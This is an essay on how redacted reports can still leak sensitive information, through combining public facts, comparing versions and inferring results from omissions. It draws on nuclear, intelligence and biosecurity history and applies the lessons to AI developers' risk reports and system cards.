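In 1964, what is now Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, had begun a much more ambitious test called the Nth Country Experiment, named after whichever country might get the bomb next. The laboratory asked young physicists with doctorates but no weapons experience to design a nuclear explosive from unclassified sources. Three took part, one of them as a replacement for another who left. They finished in about two and a half years, and the laboratory judged their design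 credible.

This is strong evidence that public facts can add up to a serious secret, but the conditions were favourable. The physicists knew that the task was possible. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it in writing and laboratory staff told them what the result would have been. A real team would have had to do without those answers or get them at great expense. The physicists also produced only a design, so they did not have to obtain materials or build a weapon. The experiment suggested that secrecy about design could delay a capable country, but that governments should not rely on it to stop one. The laboratory later released its summary report with large parts removed.

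A federal court faced this question in 1979, when the government asked it to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer and former Air Force pilot with a degree in economics, said he had written it using only public sources, interviews and tours of government plants. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it.

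The government argued in *United States v. Progressive* that public facts could become dangerous, and subject to censorship, once somebody collected and synthesised them. This went beyond the Marchetti ruling, which had left anyone free to repeat public facts. Judge Robert Warren blocked the article in March. He thought it might help a medium-sized country develop a weapon faster, though he didn't consider it a do-it-yourself guide. He also noted that Morland had needed skill to recognise which facts were relevant and to ask the right questions. On this view, selecting the facts contributed as much to the danger as the facts themselves.

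The injunction lasted about six months. During the case, a researcher for the defence found a sensitive weapons report, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. In September, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had studied the same subject as a hobby. The government then dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. No appeals court ruled on whether the government can suppress a synthesis of public facts.

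The government had a reasonable point about synthesis, since Morland's work clearly added something to his sources. But other people could read those sources too, so stopping one writer gained little time. The lawsuit also strengthened Morland's account, which had been an amateur's informed guess. Four physicists from Argonne National Laboratory warned Senator John Glenn that the government's own court papers had confirmed that the article was substantially right. An expert's confirmation can help a reader more than another fact, which is also why a grader's verdict in a red-team transcript needs careful handling.

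### When two versions of a page disagree

Sometimes the text missing from a redacted document appears in another copy of it. Columbia University's Declassification Engine, a project led by the historian Matthew Connelly and the statistician David Madigan, gathered declassified US government records in the early 2010s. Its researchers looked for documents that the government had released more than once and compared the versions. Text that one reviewer had covered was sometimes visible in the other version, so the researchers could read it without measuring the gap or guessing at its contents.

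Suppose one editor redacts the first three paragraphs of a five-paragraph document, and another redacts the last three. A reader with both versions is missing only the middle paragraph, because each version shows two paragraphs that the other hides. If the second editor had redacted only the middle paragraph, the first version would add nothing to the second. Anthropic's plan to give ordinary staff a more complete copy of a risk report than the public gets is safer in this respect, as long as the public copy redacts everything that the staff copy redacts.

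Official reviewers disagree often enough that one redacts what another releases. The Knight First Amendment Institute reports that it is not unusual for the State Department to approve a document for release and the CIA to insist that it stay secret. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (Souza, Coelho and colleagues, 2016) reports similar inconsistency in State Department cables from the 1970s. Software trained on nearly a million of the cables identified 90% of the classified ones while wrongly flagging fewer than 11% of the others. Many of its apparent errors were cables that officials had classified too strictly or too loosely. The paper suggests using such software to advise officials, which could make redactions more consistent.

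Readers can also learn where to look by comparing versions. Marchetti's publisher printed his book in 1974 with blank spaces where the CIA had insisted on deletions, and with bold type for passages the CIA had first tried to remove and then allowed. The bold passages were no longer secret, but they showed readers what the agency worried about. Dropping a paragraph from a later edition of an AI report would draw attention to it in the same way, and anyone who saved the first edition could read it.

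### Several accounts of one model

A system card, a risk report, an evaluator's summary and a government institute's account of its tests may all describe the same model. If the developer sells shares, its lawyers also prepare securities filings, which must give investors important facts about matters such as spending and business risks. Each document may be properly edited, but the editors have different readers in mind, and perhaps none of them has seen all the documents.

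The risk grows with the number of editors. If each of five editors has a 5% chance of letting a particular sensitive fact through, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 23%. In practice, their mistakes are rarely fully independent. Editors who work from the same list of withheld facts will make fewer mistakes, but they will all miss whatever the list omits.

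Readers can also learn a fact that no editor let through. For example, a system card might give a model's total score on 40 tasks in four categories but redact the score for one category. If an evaluator's summary then gives the scores for the other three, anyone can find the redacted score by subtraction. National statistics offices have long dealt with this problem by withholding a second number whenever the first could be recovered from a total. A laboratory can do the same, but only if somebody checks both documents together.

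METR provided a harmless example of such a derivation in November 2026. OpenAI had published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, with a record of its base models' pretraining loss. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR used these data to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. It could then compare that ratio with the slowdown suggested by standard scaling laws, the formulas that predict how loss falls as developers use more computing power and data.

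This was ordinary analysis of figures that OpenAI had chosen to publish, and it was useful to the public. But publishing a series of numbers also discloses every rate and ratio that a reader can calculate from it. An editor who wanted to withhold a growth rate would have to withhold or coarsen the series as well.

The obvious precaution is for one person to keep a register of withheld facts and check each new document against everything already published. This works well for a developer's own publications, but it is much less attractive for reports by an evaluator or a government institute. If a company can remove harmless facts from those reports by arguing that they might combine with others, it has a veto that is very hard to challenge. Pozen's criticism of intelligence agencies applies with more force here, since a company has rivals and investors to consider as well as public safety.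 An evaluator could reasonably ask the company to name the other documents and the conclusion a reader would draw, even if neither of them can publish the answer.

Even with a register, the developer also can't retract what other people have published, such as the UK AI Security Institute's account of its July tests. The developer has to assume that readers already know what those posts contain.

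### What AI adds

Combining harmless disclosures into a harmful one used to require an expert with a lot of time. AI search has reduced the work, though the evidence comes from easier tasks. *BrowseComp* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Typically the answer has to fit several clues scattered across the web. People who tried the questions gave up on about 70% of them after two hours. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered about 2% with a web browser, and its Deep Research agent, built for long searches, answered about half. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 84%.

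The questions help a model considerably by supplying the relevant clues and guaranteeing that they lead to a single answer. A determined reader of AI reports has thousands of facts, doesn't know which ones belong together, and can't be sure that any combination will reveal the withheld passage. Judge Warren credited Morland with the skill of picking out the facts that belong together. Models may be acquiring this skill, as David Relman's session with a chatbot suggested, but they are still limited in finding the pieces, as were the models that Wen and Li tested.

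AI can also increase the number of disclosures available to combine. In October 2026 the Pentagon ordered a trial of an AI system to help decide what is classified, partly because it has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warned that such a system might accelerate an "aggregate" effect, in which adversaries work out sensitive information from separately declassified items (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). The article doesn't measure this effect, and faster release would also reduce needless secrecy.

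Some officials would rather withhold individually harmless facts. In July 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for broad power to keep unclassified records from the public, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*. Transparency advocates said this could greatly reduce scrutiny of the largest federal agency. AI companies that did the same could easily defend each omission, but might leave very little in their reports.

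The same tools make mosaic claims easier to test. A developer running the pre-release test that Charpentier and Lison recommend can give an AI agent the draft and every public document about the model. If the agent recovers something withheld, the developer learns which visible facts it used and can remove those instead of whole pages. An outside evaluator with access to the full text could repeat the test when a company says a seemingly harmless figure is too dangerous to publish. If the agent can't recover anything else that was withheld, with or without the figure, the company's claim is weaker, though not refuted.

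## Can the decision to withhold reveal the result?

Readers who know when a developer withholds information can sometimes infer the result it withheld. Under the Frontier Model Forum's guidance, a developer may publish much more detail after a reassuring biological test than after a worrying one, so a reader who knows this can infer the result from the amount of detail.

### What readers can infer from silence

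Suppose a test can have only two outcomes, and a developer follows one of two policies:

| Policy | After a reassuring test | After a worrying test | What missing detail means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results-dependent disclosure | Publish detail | Withhold detail | The test was worrying |
| Same detail for every result | Withhold detail | Withhold detail | Nothing about the result |

Under the first policy, the developer can remove every number from its report and still give away the outcome.

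Real developers are less consistent. They may withhold detail after a reassuring test to protect a trade secret, or because nobody had time to write it up. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much a reader can still infer. Take some invented figures. Before the report appears, a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the test was worrying. The developer withholds detail after 90% of worrying tests and 10% of reassuring ones. If the detail is missing, then:

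P(worrying | withheld) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

If the developer publishes the detail, the same calculation gives less than 3%. The estimate depends on how much the two rates of withholding differ. If the developer withheld detail after half of its reassuring tests, the 69% would fall to 31%. If it withheld detail equally often after both kinds of test, the reader's estimate would stay at 20%.

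In the original example, a reader who treated every omission as bad news would be wrong nearly a third of the time. Results-dependent disclosure therefore also hurts developers that leave something out for innocent reasons, because they look the same as those hiding something alarming.

Readers can infer a result from a missing detail only if they expected the detail. They might expect it because the last three system cards included it, or because the same report describes its chemical tests fully and its biological tests hardly at all. Vague wording can prompt the same inference. If six reports name the branch of biology and the seventh mentions only "biology", as the Forum's guidance allows, a careful reader will wonder why.

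### The missing fission papers

In 1942 a Soviet physicist drew a famous inference from silence in American physics journals. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how that silence began. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues in several countries not to publish research on nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, because he feared that Germany would use it to build a bomb. The attempt failed when a team in Paris decided to publish. In June 1940, after two Berkeley physicists published a step on the way to making plutonium, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee first. The committee cleared harmless papers and withheld the rest, so publication depended on what the researchers had found.

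Georgy Flyorov, also spelled Flerov, had helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. He wanted the Soviet Union to resume the nuclear research it had suspended in 1941. According to a 1995 New York Review of Books article on David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, Flyorov found that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to start one too.

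Flyorov could notice the gap because he worked in the field and knew what the journals normally contained. But the gap did not prove that the Americans had a bomb project. Soviet nuclear research had stopped because most physicists had moved to other war work, and American physicists could have done the same. Nuclear papers might have disappeared from the journals even without a bomb project, though probably not so completely.

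The effect of his inference is less certain. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. The New York Review of Books doubts that the letter would have been enough by itself, since Soviet spies had also obtained a British report concluding that an atomic bomb was feasible. An archive summary by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, attributes the small programme that Stalin began in late 1942 or early 1943 to both his scientists and his spies. Some Russian accounts say another letter, which Flyorov sent to a senior science official, was decisive.

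The Americans may still have been right to stay silent. One result they withheld was that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists measured the absorption wrongly, gave up on carbon and turned to a much rarer material they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Flyorov inferred from the silence that a project existed, but the silence also kept a crucial technical fact from the Germans. An AI developer might reasonably accept the same trade if the details of a test are much more dangerous than its outcome.

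### The sentence that disappeared

The US government published its account of the atomic bomb project, known as the Smyth Report, a few days after the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945. The army printed about 1,000 copies, and Princeton University Press brought out a new edition in September. Most of the changes were cosmetic, but somebody had removed a sentence about how an unforeseen side effect of fission had nearly prevented the reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, from working. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had considered this a borderline secret when he decided what the report could include.

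The Soviet Union soon published a Russian translation, based mainly on the Princeton edition. In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish compared the versions and found the deleted sentence in the Russian text, word for word. He concluded that at least one Soviet technical expert had studied the report closely, and that the Americans had to treat the information as compromised.

The translators had clearly used more than one edition. They may not have needed the rare army printing, because the British edition of 1945 and an American government reprint of 1947 reportedly kept the sentence. Kramish's comparison doesn't show whether the deletion made Soviet scientists take the problem more seriously or whether the translators simply restored everything they found. Still, anyone who compared the editions could see which sentence the Americans had regretted publishing. Likewise, if an AI developer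 quietly cuts a test result from the second version of a system card, readers can identify it by comparing the two versions.

### Neither confirm nor deny

One way to stop people learning from a refusal is to give the same refusal whatever the truth is. US government agencies sometimes do this when somebody requests records under the Freedom of Information Act. Lawyers call it a Glomar response.

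In March 1975 news organisations reported that the Hughes Glomar Explorer, officially a private research vessel, belonged to the US government. ACLU of D.C.'s *Connell v. CIA* explains that the CIA was using the ship to try to salvage a sunken Soviet submarine. A journalist, Harriet Phillippi, asked the CIA for records of its attempts to keep the story out of the news. Admitting that such records existed would have confirmed that the agency was involved, even though she hadn't asked what the ship was for. According to the Office of Government Information Services (2024), which is part of the National Archives, the CIA replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny" that it had the information, and that the information would be classified if it existed.

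Refusing to say whether records exist protects a secret only if an agency also refuses when it has nothing to hide. Suppose the CIA said "we have no records" whenever that was true and refused to answer only when it had some. Every refusal would then reveal that records exist. In guidance from 1986, the Justice Department gave the example of a request whose answer would show whether a particular person had been the subject of a criminal investigation. An agency has to refuse such requests even for people it has never investigated, or its refusals will expose the people it has. The guidance allows this kind of refusal only when a yes or a no would itself reveal something the law protects. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, applied much the same test in 2007 and restated it in 2025.

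In Phillippi's own case, *Harriet Ann Phillippi, Appellant, v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit overturned a lower court's decision in the CIA's favour because the judge had relied on secret statements too soon. The majority held that the agency first had to explain its refusal in public, in as much detail as possible, and that Phillippi had to have a chance to challenge the explanation. One judge dissented, arguing that a separate law already exempted the CIA. The judges didn't rule that the agency could refuse to answer, although the ACLU of D.C. cites the case that way and it is often remembered as a victory for the CIA.

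The government couldn't keep its answers consistent. By the time of the ruling, it had to back away from its original refusal to confirm or deny any involvement with the ship because of documents it had disclosed in a Los Angeles tax case. In 1977 the new Carter administration stopped refusing to say whether the records existed, according to a later D.C. Circuit opinion. Courts have since held agencies to what they say elsewhere. EPIC's *Federal Appeals Court Rejects "Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Defense for Government Secrecy* (2013) describes a ruling against the CIA over records on drone strikes, because the agency itself had acknowledged having them. In a similar case against the National Security Agency, widespread news reports did not count as an acknowledgement.

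When an agency refuses uniformly, outsiders cannot tell whether it has nothing to report or is hiding misconduct. A judge can read the agency's secret explanation, but the D.C. Circuit observed in 1976 that nobody seeking the information is then present to criticise it. The refusal also has to cover many harmless requests. In guidance on especially sensitive records, the Department of Justice rejected the Glomar response because agencies would have to use it so widely that it would greatly limit public access. For those records, Congress had created exclusions, which hide more but are less candid, because they let an agency respond as if the records were not subject to the act.

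An AI developer could refuse to say, for every model, whether a test had found a dangerous biological capability. It would then be unable to reassure anyone when tests found no such capability. Its actions might still reveal the result. If its published policy requires stricter safeguards once a model crosses a threshold, people can infer the result when the safeguards appear. A visible black bar is also a small confirmation that something exists, and METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

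### The finding is also a disclosure

A developer that announces a worrying result reveals that a capability exists and in which field, even if it removes all the supporting detail. The Forum generally wants public reports to give overall risk levels, but warns that a headline finding may be too sensitive to publish if it confirms a specific new biological threat.

People had a similar argument about the Smyth Report. Groves kept technical details secret but let the report name the methods of producing bomb material that had worked, because he thought newspaper readers would learn that much anyway. Critics answered that the broad picture was the valuable part, since anyone who knew which methods worked would discover the details themselves. According to the New York Review of Books, Soviet scientists did benefit from knowing that the bomb would work and from using the Smyth Report to choose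 between methods. But they also had a detailed description of the plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and they still checked everything themselves because they couldn't be sure it was reliable. The Soviet case therefore can't show how much the broad picture would have helped on its own.

The argument for withholding even the headline is that publishing it creates an attention hazard, as American warnings about bioterrorism did with al-Qaeda. Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024), in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, cite a 1999 email in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the group's leader, wrote that its enemies had drawn its attention to biological weapons by repeatedly "expressing concerns that they can be produced simply". The claim that these weapons were easy to produce caught his attention even though it came with no instructions. A report that an AI model makes them easier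 to produce would be a similar claim.

They also give a deliberately contrived calculation of how much early publicity could add to the risk. In it, a design for a new weapon accounts for 5 percentage points of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years. If nobody publicises the design, others will rediscover it in ten years, which leaves 20 years of exposure. Publicising it now extends the exposure to 30 years and adds 2.5 points to the risk. The calculation leaves out any defences that people build because of the warning. If those defences cut the risk from the weapon by a third, it would fall from 7.5 points back to 5, and with better defences the early warning would save lives.

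Bakerlee and Alexanian doubt that defenders would usually gain that much in biology. Engineers can normally patch a software flaw, but fixing a weakness in a biological system is often much harder. The best responses to a specific threat may also be measures governments should take anyway, such as improving indoor air and developing vaccines that can be adapted quickly. These are good reasons to withhold the name of a pathogen, but weaker reasons to withhold the finding that AI has increased the danger, because that finding could affect how soon governments fund those measures and how much they spend.

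*Bioinfohazards*, by Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, describes the harms of secrecy. Researchers can't develop countermeasures to a danger they have never heard of, laboratories don't tighten their procedures, and politicians don't fund defences that the public sees no need for. Most of the paper's examples are invented, but one comes from the early 1970s, when a graduate student mentioned to others that her laboratory might use a virus to put bacterial DNA into mammalian cells. That rough description was enough for a scientist to point out that the virus caused tumours in small animals, a danger the laboratory had not fully thought through.

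I expect the balance to depend mostly on how specific the finding is. By late 2026, newspapers had already reported that chatbots could give scientists dangerous biological advice, so another report that a model has crossed a broad biological threshold draws little new attention to the idea. The public and defenders still learn something important about that model from it. But a finding that a model can help with one particular, little-known method shortens an attacker's search, and most readers have no use for it. Bakerlee and Alexanian similarly consider it generally safe to discuss how well language models can provide information about well-known biological weapons, but not how well the models can come up with new ones.

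### Making the silence less informative

Before running a test, a developer can decide what it will publish and leave a dated copy of the rules with an outside party. It then can't invent a reason for secrecy after seeing a bad result. But withholding details still signals a bad result if the rule is to publish them only when the result is good. Announcing that rule in advance would make the signal clearer, because readers would know exactly what an omission meant.

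The rule therefore also has to require the same level of detail for every outcome. That level must be low enough to be safe after the worst plausible result, so public reports would omit harmless detail about all the reassuring tests. In the earlier example, those are four tests in every five, and the detail is withheld to avoid exposing the fifth. Outsiders would also find reassuring claims harder to check, which is why some of the Forum's experts wanted more detail about those tests. A developer could keep the public version uniform and show an independent reviewer the full evidence for every test.

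The developer can avoid much of the problem by stating the overall result. If a report says that a model has crossed the biological threshold, the missing detail gives readers no further evidence of that. But if the report fully describes only four of the five biological tests, readers may still learn that the fifth was responsible. Uniform detail matters most between tests in the same field.

A developer can make a result safer to publish by reporting only a broad band, such as below the average novice, between the average novice and the average expert, or above the average expert. A whole-number percentage score can carry up to 6.7 bits of information, while a choice of three bands carries at most 1.6. The developer has to fix the bands before the test, since otherwise it could draw them to put an unwelcome score in whichever band it preferred. Bands also make it harder for honest readers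 to see how quickly a danger is growing. A model that improves from the bottom of a band to the top appears not to have changed, while one that gains a single point at a boundary appears to have improved a lot.

As of 2026, published rules include parts of these remedies. McCaslin and colleagues' standard applies the same criteria whatever the result, which discourages developers from leaving out basic facts about method when the result is bad. Anthropic's rules for labelling redactions make its redactions easier to see, but don't stop it from redacting more often after worrying tests than after reassuring ones.

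Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer keeps those two rates equal, because they would need the withheld results to count them, but a reviewer with the full text could. The reviewer would have to report the answer carefully, since publishing both rates would give a determined reader the figures needed for Bayes' rule. The reviewer could safely state that the developer withheld detail about equally often after good and bad results. If the rates were very different, the reviewer could ask the developer to change its practice before the next report, but disclosing the difference publicly would make every existing gap more revealing.

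## What happened when biologists proposed to publish dangerous findings with parts removed?

Biologists argued about how to publish dangerous findings long before AI developers had any to report, and they have seldom removed anything. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists disputes over the 1918 flu virus, two kinds of bird flu and horsepox (a relative of smallpox), and editors and reviewers eventually favoured publication in each. Redaction was a serious option in one of those disputes, over H5N1 bird flu, and scientists have since tried it at least twice more.

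### Two bird flu papers

By 2011, H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison each led a team that altered the virus so it could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads in humans. Until then, nobody was sure whether the virus could evolve to spread among mammals. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

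White House security staff saw the manuscripts and took their concerns to the health department, according to *H5N1* (2014) by Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who served on an expert committee called the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The department asked the board for advice. The board had no legal power over the journals (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). It recommended that they publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. The vote was unanimous, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. Lewis and colleagues later wrote that the board had advised against publishing the papers, but the board's own account says it wanted them published in redacted form.

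The board thought the details could do enormous harm and offered no comparable immediate benefit to public health. Its chair, the microbiologist Paul Keim, described the worst cases as "just enormous" in Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. The virologist Vincent Racaniello disagreed, arguing in National Geographic's *Should the new flu stay secret?* that Fouchier's finding, unlike the plans for a nuclear weapon, enabled only more experiments. He added that the best experiments often come from unknown scientists with a fresh view, whom a list of approved readers would probably exclude.

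Fouchier's team also disagreed with the board but sent *Science* a revised version in December, according to CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*.

### No way to share the rest

The board's plan would work only if flu researchers and health officials could read what the journals left out. Otherwise a country monitoring its own poultry would learn that dangerous mutations were possible but not which ones to look for. NIH, which had funded the studies, said in its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) that the government was working on secure access for people with a legitimate need.

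American policy made it difficult to publish the papers with parts removed. Since 1985 it had recognised only open publication and classification, according to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function*. Classifying the papers was impractical because the teams had done the work in unclassified laboratories. Export controls were another obstacle. They generally exempt research that anyone can read, but sending a withheld section to chosen scientists abroad might require a licence. The Dutch government also invoked European export rules.

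In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together 22 experts, including Fouchier, Kawaoka, Keim and editors from both journals. They agreed unanimously that nobody could quickly set up a system for sharing the redacted details, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012). The group preferred to delay both papers and then publish them in full. UN News' *Experts decide to delay publication of flu virus research after UN-organized talks* (2012) reported that the group thought this would benefit public health more than rushing out partial versions. Keim opposed full publication, as did Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded the studies.

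The choice of participants may have influenced this outcome. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, told CIDRAP News that the many scientists taking part and the WHO's wish to protect a fragile agreement on sharing virus samples between countries would have tilted the outcome against restrictions. He thought "How safe is safe enough?" was a question of values that society should answer, rather than experts with a stake in the answer.

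### The board reverses itself

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's once he had made some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the papers would not enable misuse in the near term. New evidence from the field suggested that knowing the specific mutations could improve surveillance. The majority also worried that other countries would see the United States as hiding useful health information and become less willing to cooperate.

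The six dissenters thought that, based on Fouchier's data, his modified viruses appeared as dangerous as the original. They also thought the paper would directly help somebody misuse the research, and they doubted its benefits. Wild viruses might evolve differently, so looking for the laboratory mutations could distract from more important ones. The dissenters also considered existing surveillance too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

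*Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research* (Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues, 2013) offers another reason for the reversal. All six authors were current or former board members, including Keim and David Relman, who would test a chatbot for an AI company more than a decade later. They recall that the board learned before the March vote that redaction was not feasible, because export controls and other factors required the journals to publish all of the methods and results or none of them. If so, the members could choose only between full publication and none, and the 12 to 6 vote doesn't show how many still preferred redaction.

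The majority still said that Fouchier's paper should not include any additional information that would let someone build a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne. Both sides wanted the government to create a secure way to share sensitive findings, and the majority expected that other research would need one very soon. The two papers appeared in full in May and June 2012.

### A toxin sequence held back

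The following year a journal published findings with a dangerous part removed, as the board had originally proposed. In October 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on what their authors believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, which existing antitoxins did not neutralise. The authors feared that a skilled person could use the toxin's genetic sequence to produce it, so they asked to withhold the sequence. The journal waived its usual rule that authors must put such data in a public database.

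Casadevall and colleagues knew of no earlier life sciences paper redacted for security reasons. They praised the journal and the authors, but asked who would count as a responsible scientist, who could have the sequence, how it would be preserved for later generations and when the secrecy would end. The journal had acted without the board, and Casadevall and colleagues knew of no formal review of whether the redaction complied with export rules.

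The authors and the journal planned to withhold the sequence until somebody had developed an antitoxin, according to CIDRAP News' *Biosecurity experts laud withholding of data on new toxin*. Tying the end of secrecy to an event instead of a date is sensible if the event removes the danger. In this case an effective antitoxin already existed. Lewis and colleagues recount that other laboratories later received strains of the bacterium that makes the toxin. In 2016 Maslanka and colleagues reported that the toxin was a hybrid resembling two known types, and that one of the existing antitoxins worked against it.

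The authors could not have known this in 2013, and withholding the sequence of a poison with no apparent treatment was a reasonable precaution. But it limited how many research groups could work on a treatment, and it probably delayed the discovery that no new one was needed. Lewis and colleagues think at least limited disclosure might have been better, because the worst plausible outcome was a new terrorist weapon rather than a global catastrophe. Keim, who had joined in praising the redaction, wrote in 2016 that scientists also had an ethical duty to enable others to counter potential harm.

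### Microsoft and the screening gap

Companies that make DNA to order screen the orders for dangerous sequences. In late 2023 researchers at Microsoft began a confidential project on a weakness in that screening. Working only on computers, they found that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that the screening software missed.

They kept this confidential while they fixed it, as computer-security researchers do with a newly discovered software flaw. Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025), by the company's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, says that they spent ten months developing the fixes with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and others, and delayed public disclosure until the fixes were widely in use. *Science* published their paper on 2 October 2025.

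The paper was public, but the team restricted access to some of its data and code. The team sorted this material into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, controls access. Researchers who want the material must give their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts then judges whether they are legitimate scientists doing relevant research. Those it approves sign an agreement that includes a non-disclosure clause before they receive anything.

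The arrangement answers most of the questions from 2013. The committee decides who counts as a responsible scientist. Material can be released more widely once the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently. Horvitz believes *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for hazardous information. Some of the people the team consulted had wanted full transparency so that others could reproduce the work and build on it, while others had wanted more restraint in what was published.

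As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of how many people have applied to IBBIS, how many the committee has approved, or how long decisions take. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether qualified researchers get the data promptly or whether anyone has used it to check the paper's results. Horvitz's post also doesn't mention export rules, so it is unclear how the arrangement deals with the problem that worried the board in 2012.

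Others have since proposed similar systems, including NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), which would apply tiers to the tools themselves. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* still recommends that publishers, funders and security agencies develop criteria for redacting methods, which suggests no agreed criteria exist yet.

### Why the attempts turned out differently

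Lewis and colleagues recommend anticipating a hazard before the research begins, asking how much the results would help good and bad actors, and disclosing the results in the way that most disadvantages the bad actors. The flu dispute went wrong at the start because the warning came when the papers were nearly ready to print. At that stage, a public argument about secrecy can reveal to bad actors which approaches experts fear most. Ehrlich agrees that somebody should have raised the concerns while the experiments were being designed. She adds that because the board met in secret, its members could not correct leaks and false reports without breaking their promise of confidentiality.

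The botulinum researchers raised the danger themselves before publishing, and the Microsoft team planned for secrecy almost from the beginning. After the flu dispute, the US government also began to consider publication before funding the work. Under a 2013 framework described by Epstein, the health department could fund certain H5N1 experiments only if it expected researchers to share the results broadly. The rule did not cover privately funded research. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from the research organisation RAND, proposes that researchers assess the hazard before a project starts, by its midpoint and at the end.

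Redaction can protect only information that has not already circulated. Fouchier had described his work at a conference in September 2011 and afterwards to journalists, according to a statement by the editor of *Science* in Bionity's *U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommends Science to publish*. The journals could still have withheld his methods, but his result was already public. The botulinum researchers, by contrast, had kept control of their sequence. Microsoft's researchers had posted an earlier paper on their project in December 2024, which is listed among Microsoft Research's publications, so the restrictions in *Science* could not protect anything that paper had disclosed. But they wrote both papers and could decide in advance what to leave out of each.

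The cases differed most in who could grant access. In 2012 no organisation was ready to hold the withheld flu data, judge requests for it and send it abroad lawfully. For the botulinum toxin, sharing strains with other laboratories eventually exposed the mistake, but there was no standing procedure for sharing the sequence. Microsoft had arranged for IBBIS to manage access by the time its paper appeared.

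The kind of danger also mattered, because companies could update their screening software before criminals read about the flaw, but nobody could update the human immune system against H5N1 in the same way. Lewis and colleagues suggest thinking of nature as one of the bad actors in the flu case. Publishing the mutations might help somebody start a pandemic, while hiding them would make it harder to notice a natural one developing, and careful editing could not have removed that conflict.

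### How far this applies to AI reports

Unlike the flu researchers, an AI developer can usually separate its finding from the dangerous part. A health official monitoring birds needs to know which mutations matter, and another virologist needs the method to repeat an experiment. But somebody reading a system card to learn whether a model could help make a weapon mainly needs the model's score, the human baseline and enough detail about the test to judge its quality. The developer can publish all of these without the model's hazardous answers.

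The Microsoft paper is closer to an AI evaluation than to the flu papers because it tested a safeguard. Readers did not need to see the dangerous designs to learn that the screening had missed them, which is probably part of why redaction worked.

The advantage disappears when the discovery is itself a method, such as a new elicitation technique. Other evaluators need the details as much as flu researchers needed to know the mutations. A body like IBBIS could share the technique with approved evaluators, much like the arrangement in the Frontier Model Forum's middle tier.

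The botulinum case also shows the risk of relying on the first test. The original authors were wrong about the antitoxin, and other scientists discovered the error by examining the bacterium themselves. An AI evaluation can also overstate or understate a model's capabilities, and an outsider who sees only the transcripts, even complete ones, may repeat the evaluators' mistake. Giving another team access to the model, with its safeguards off if necessary, would be a stronger check and would not require publishing anything hazardous.

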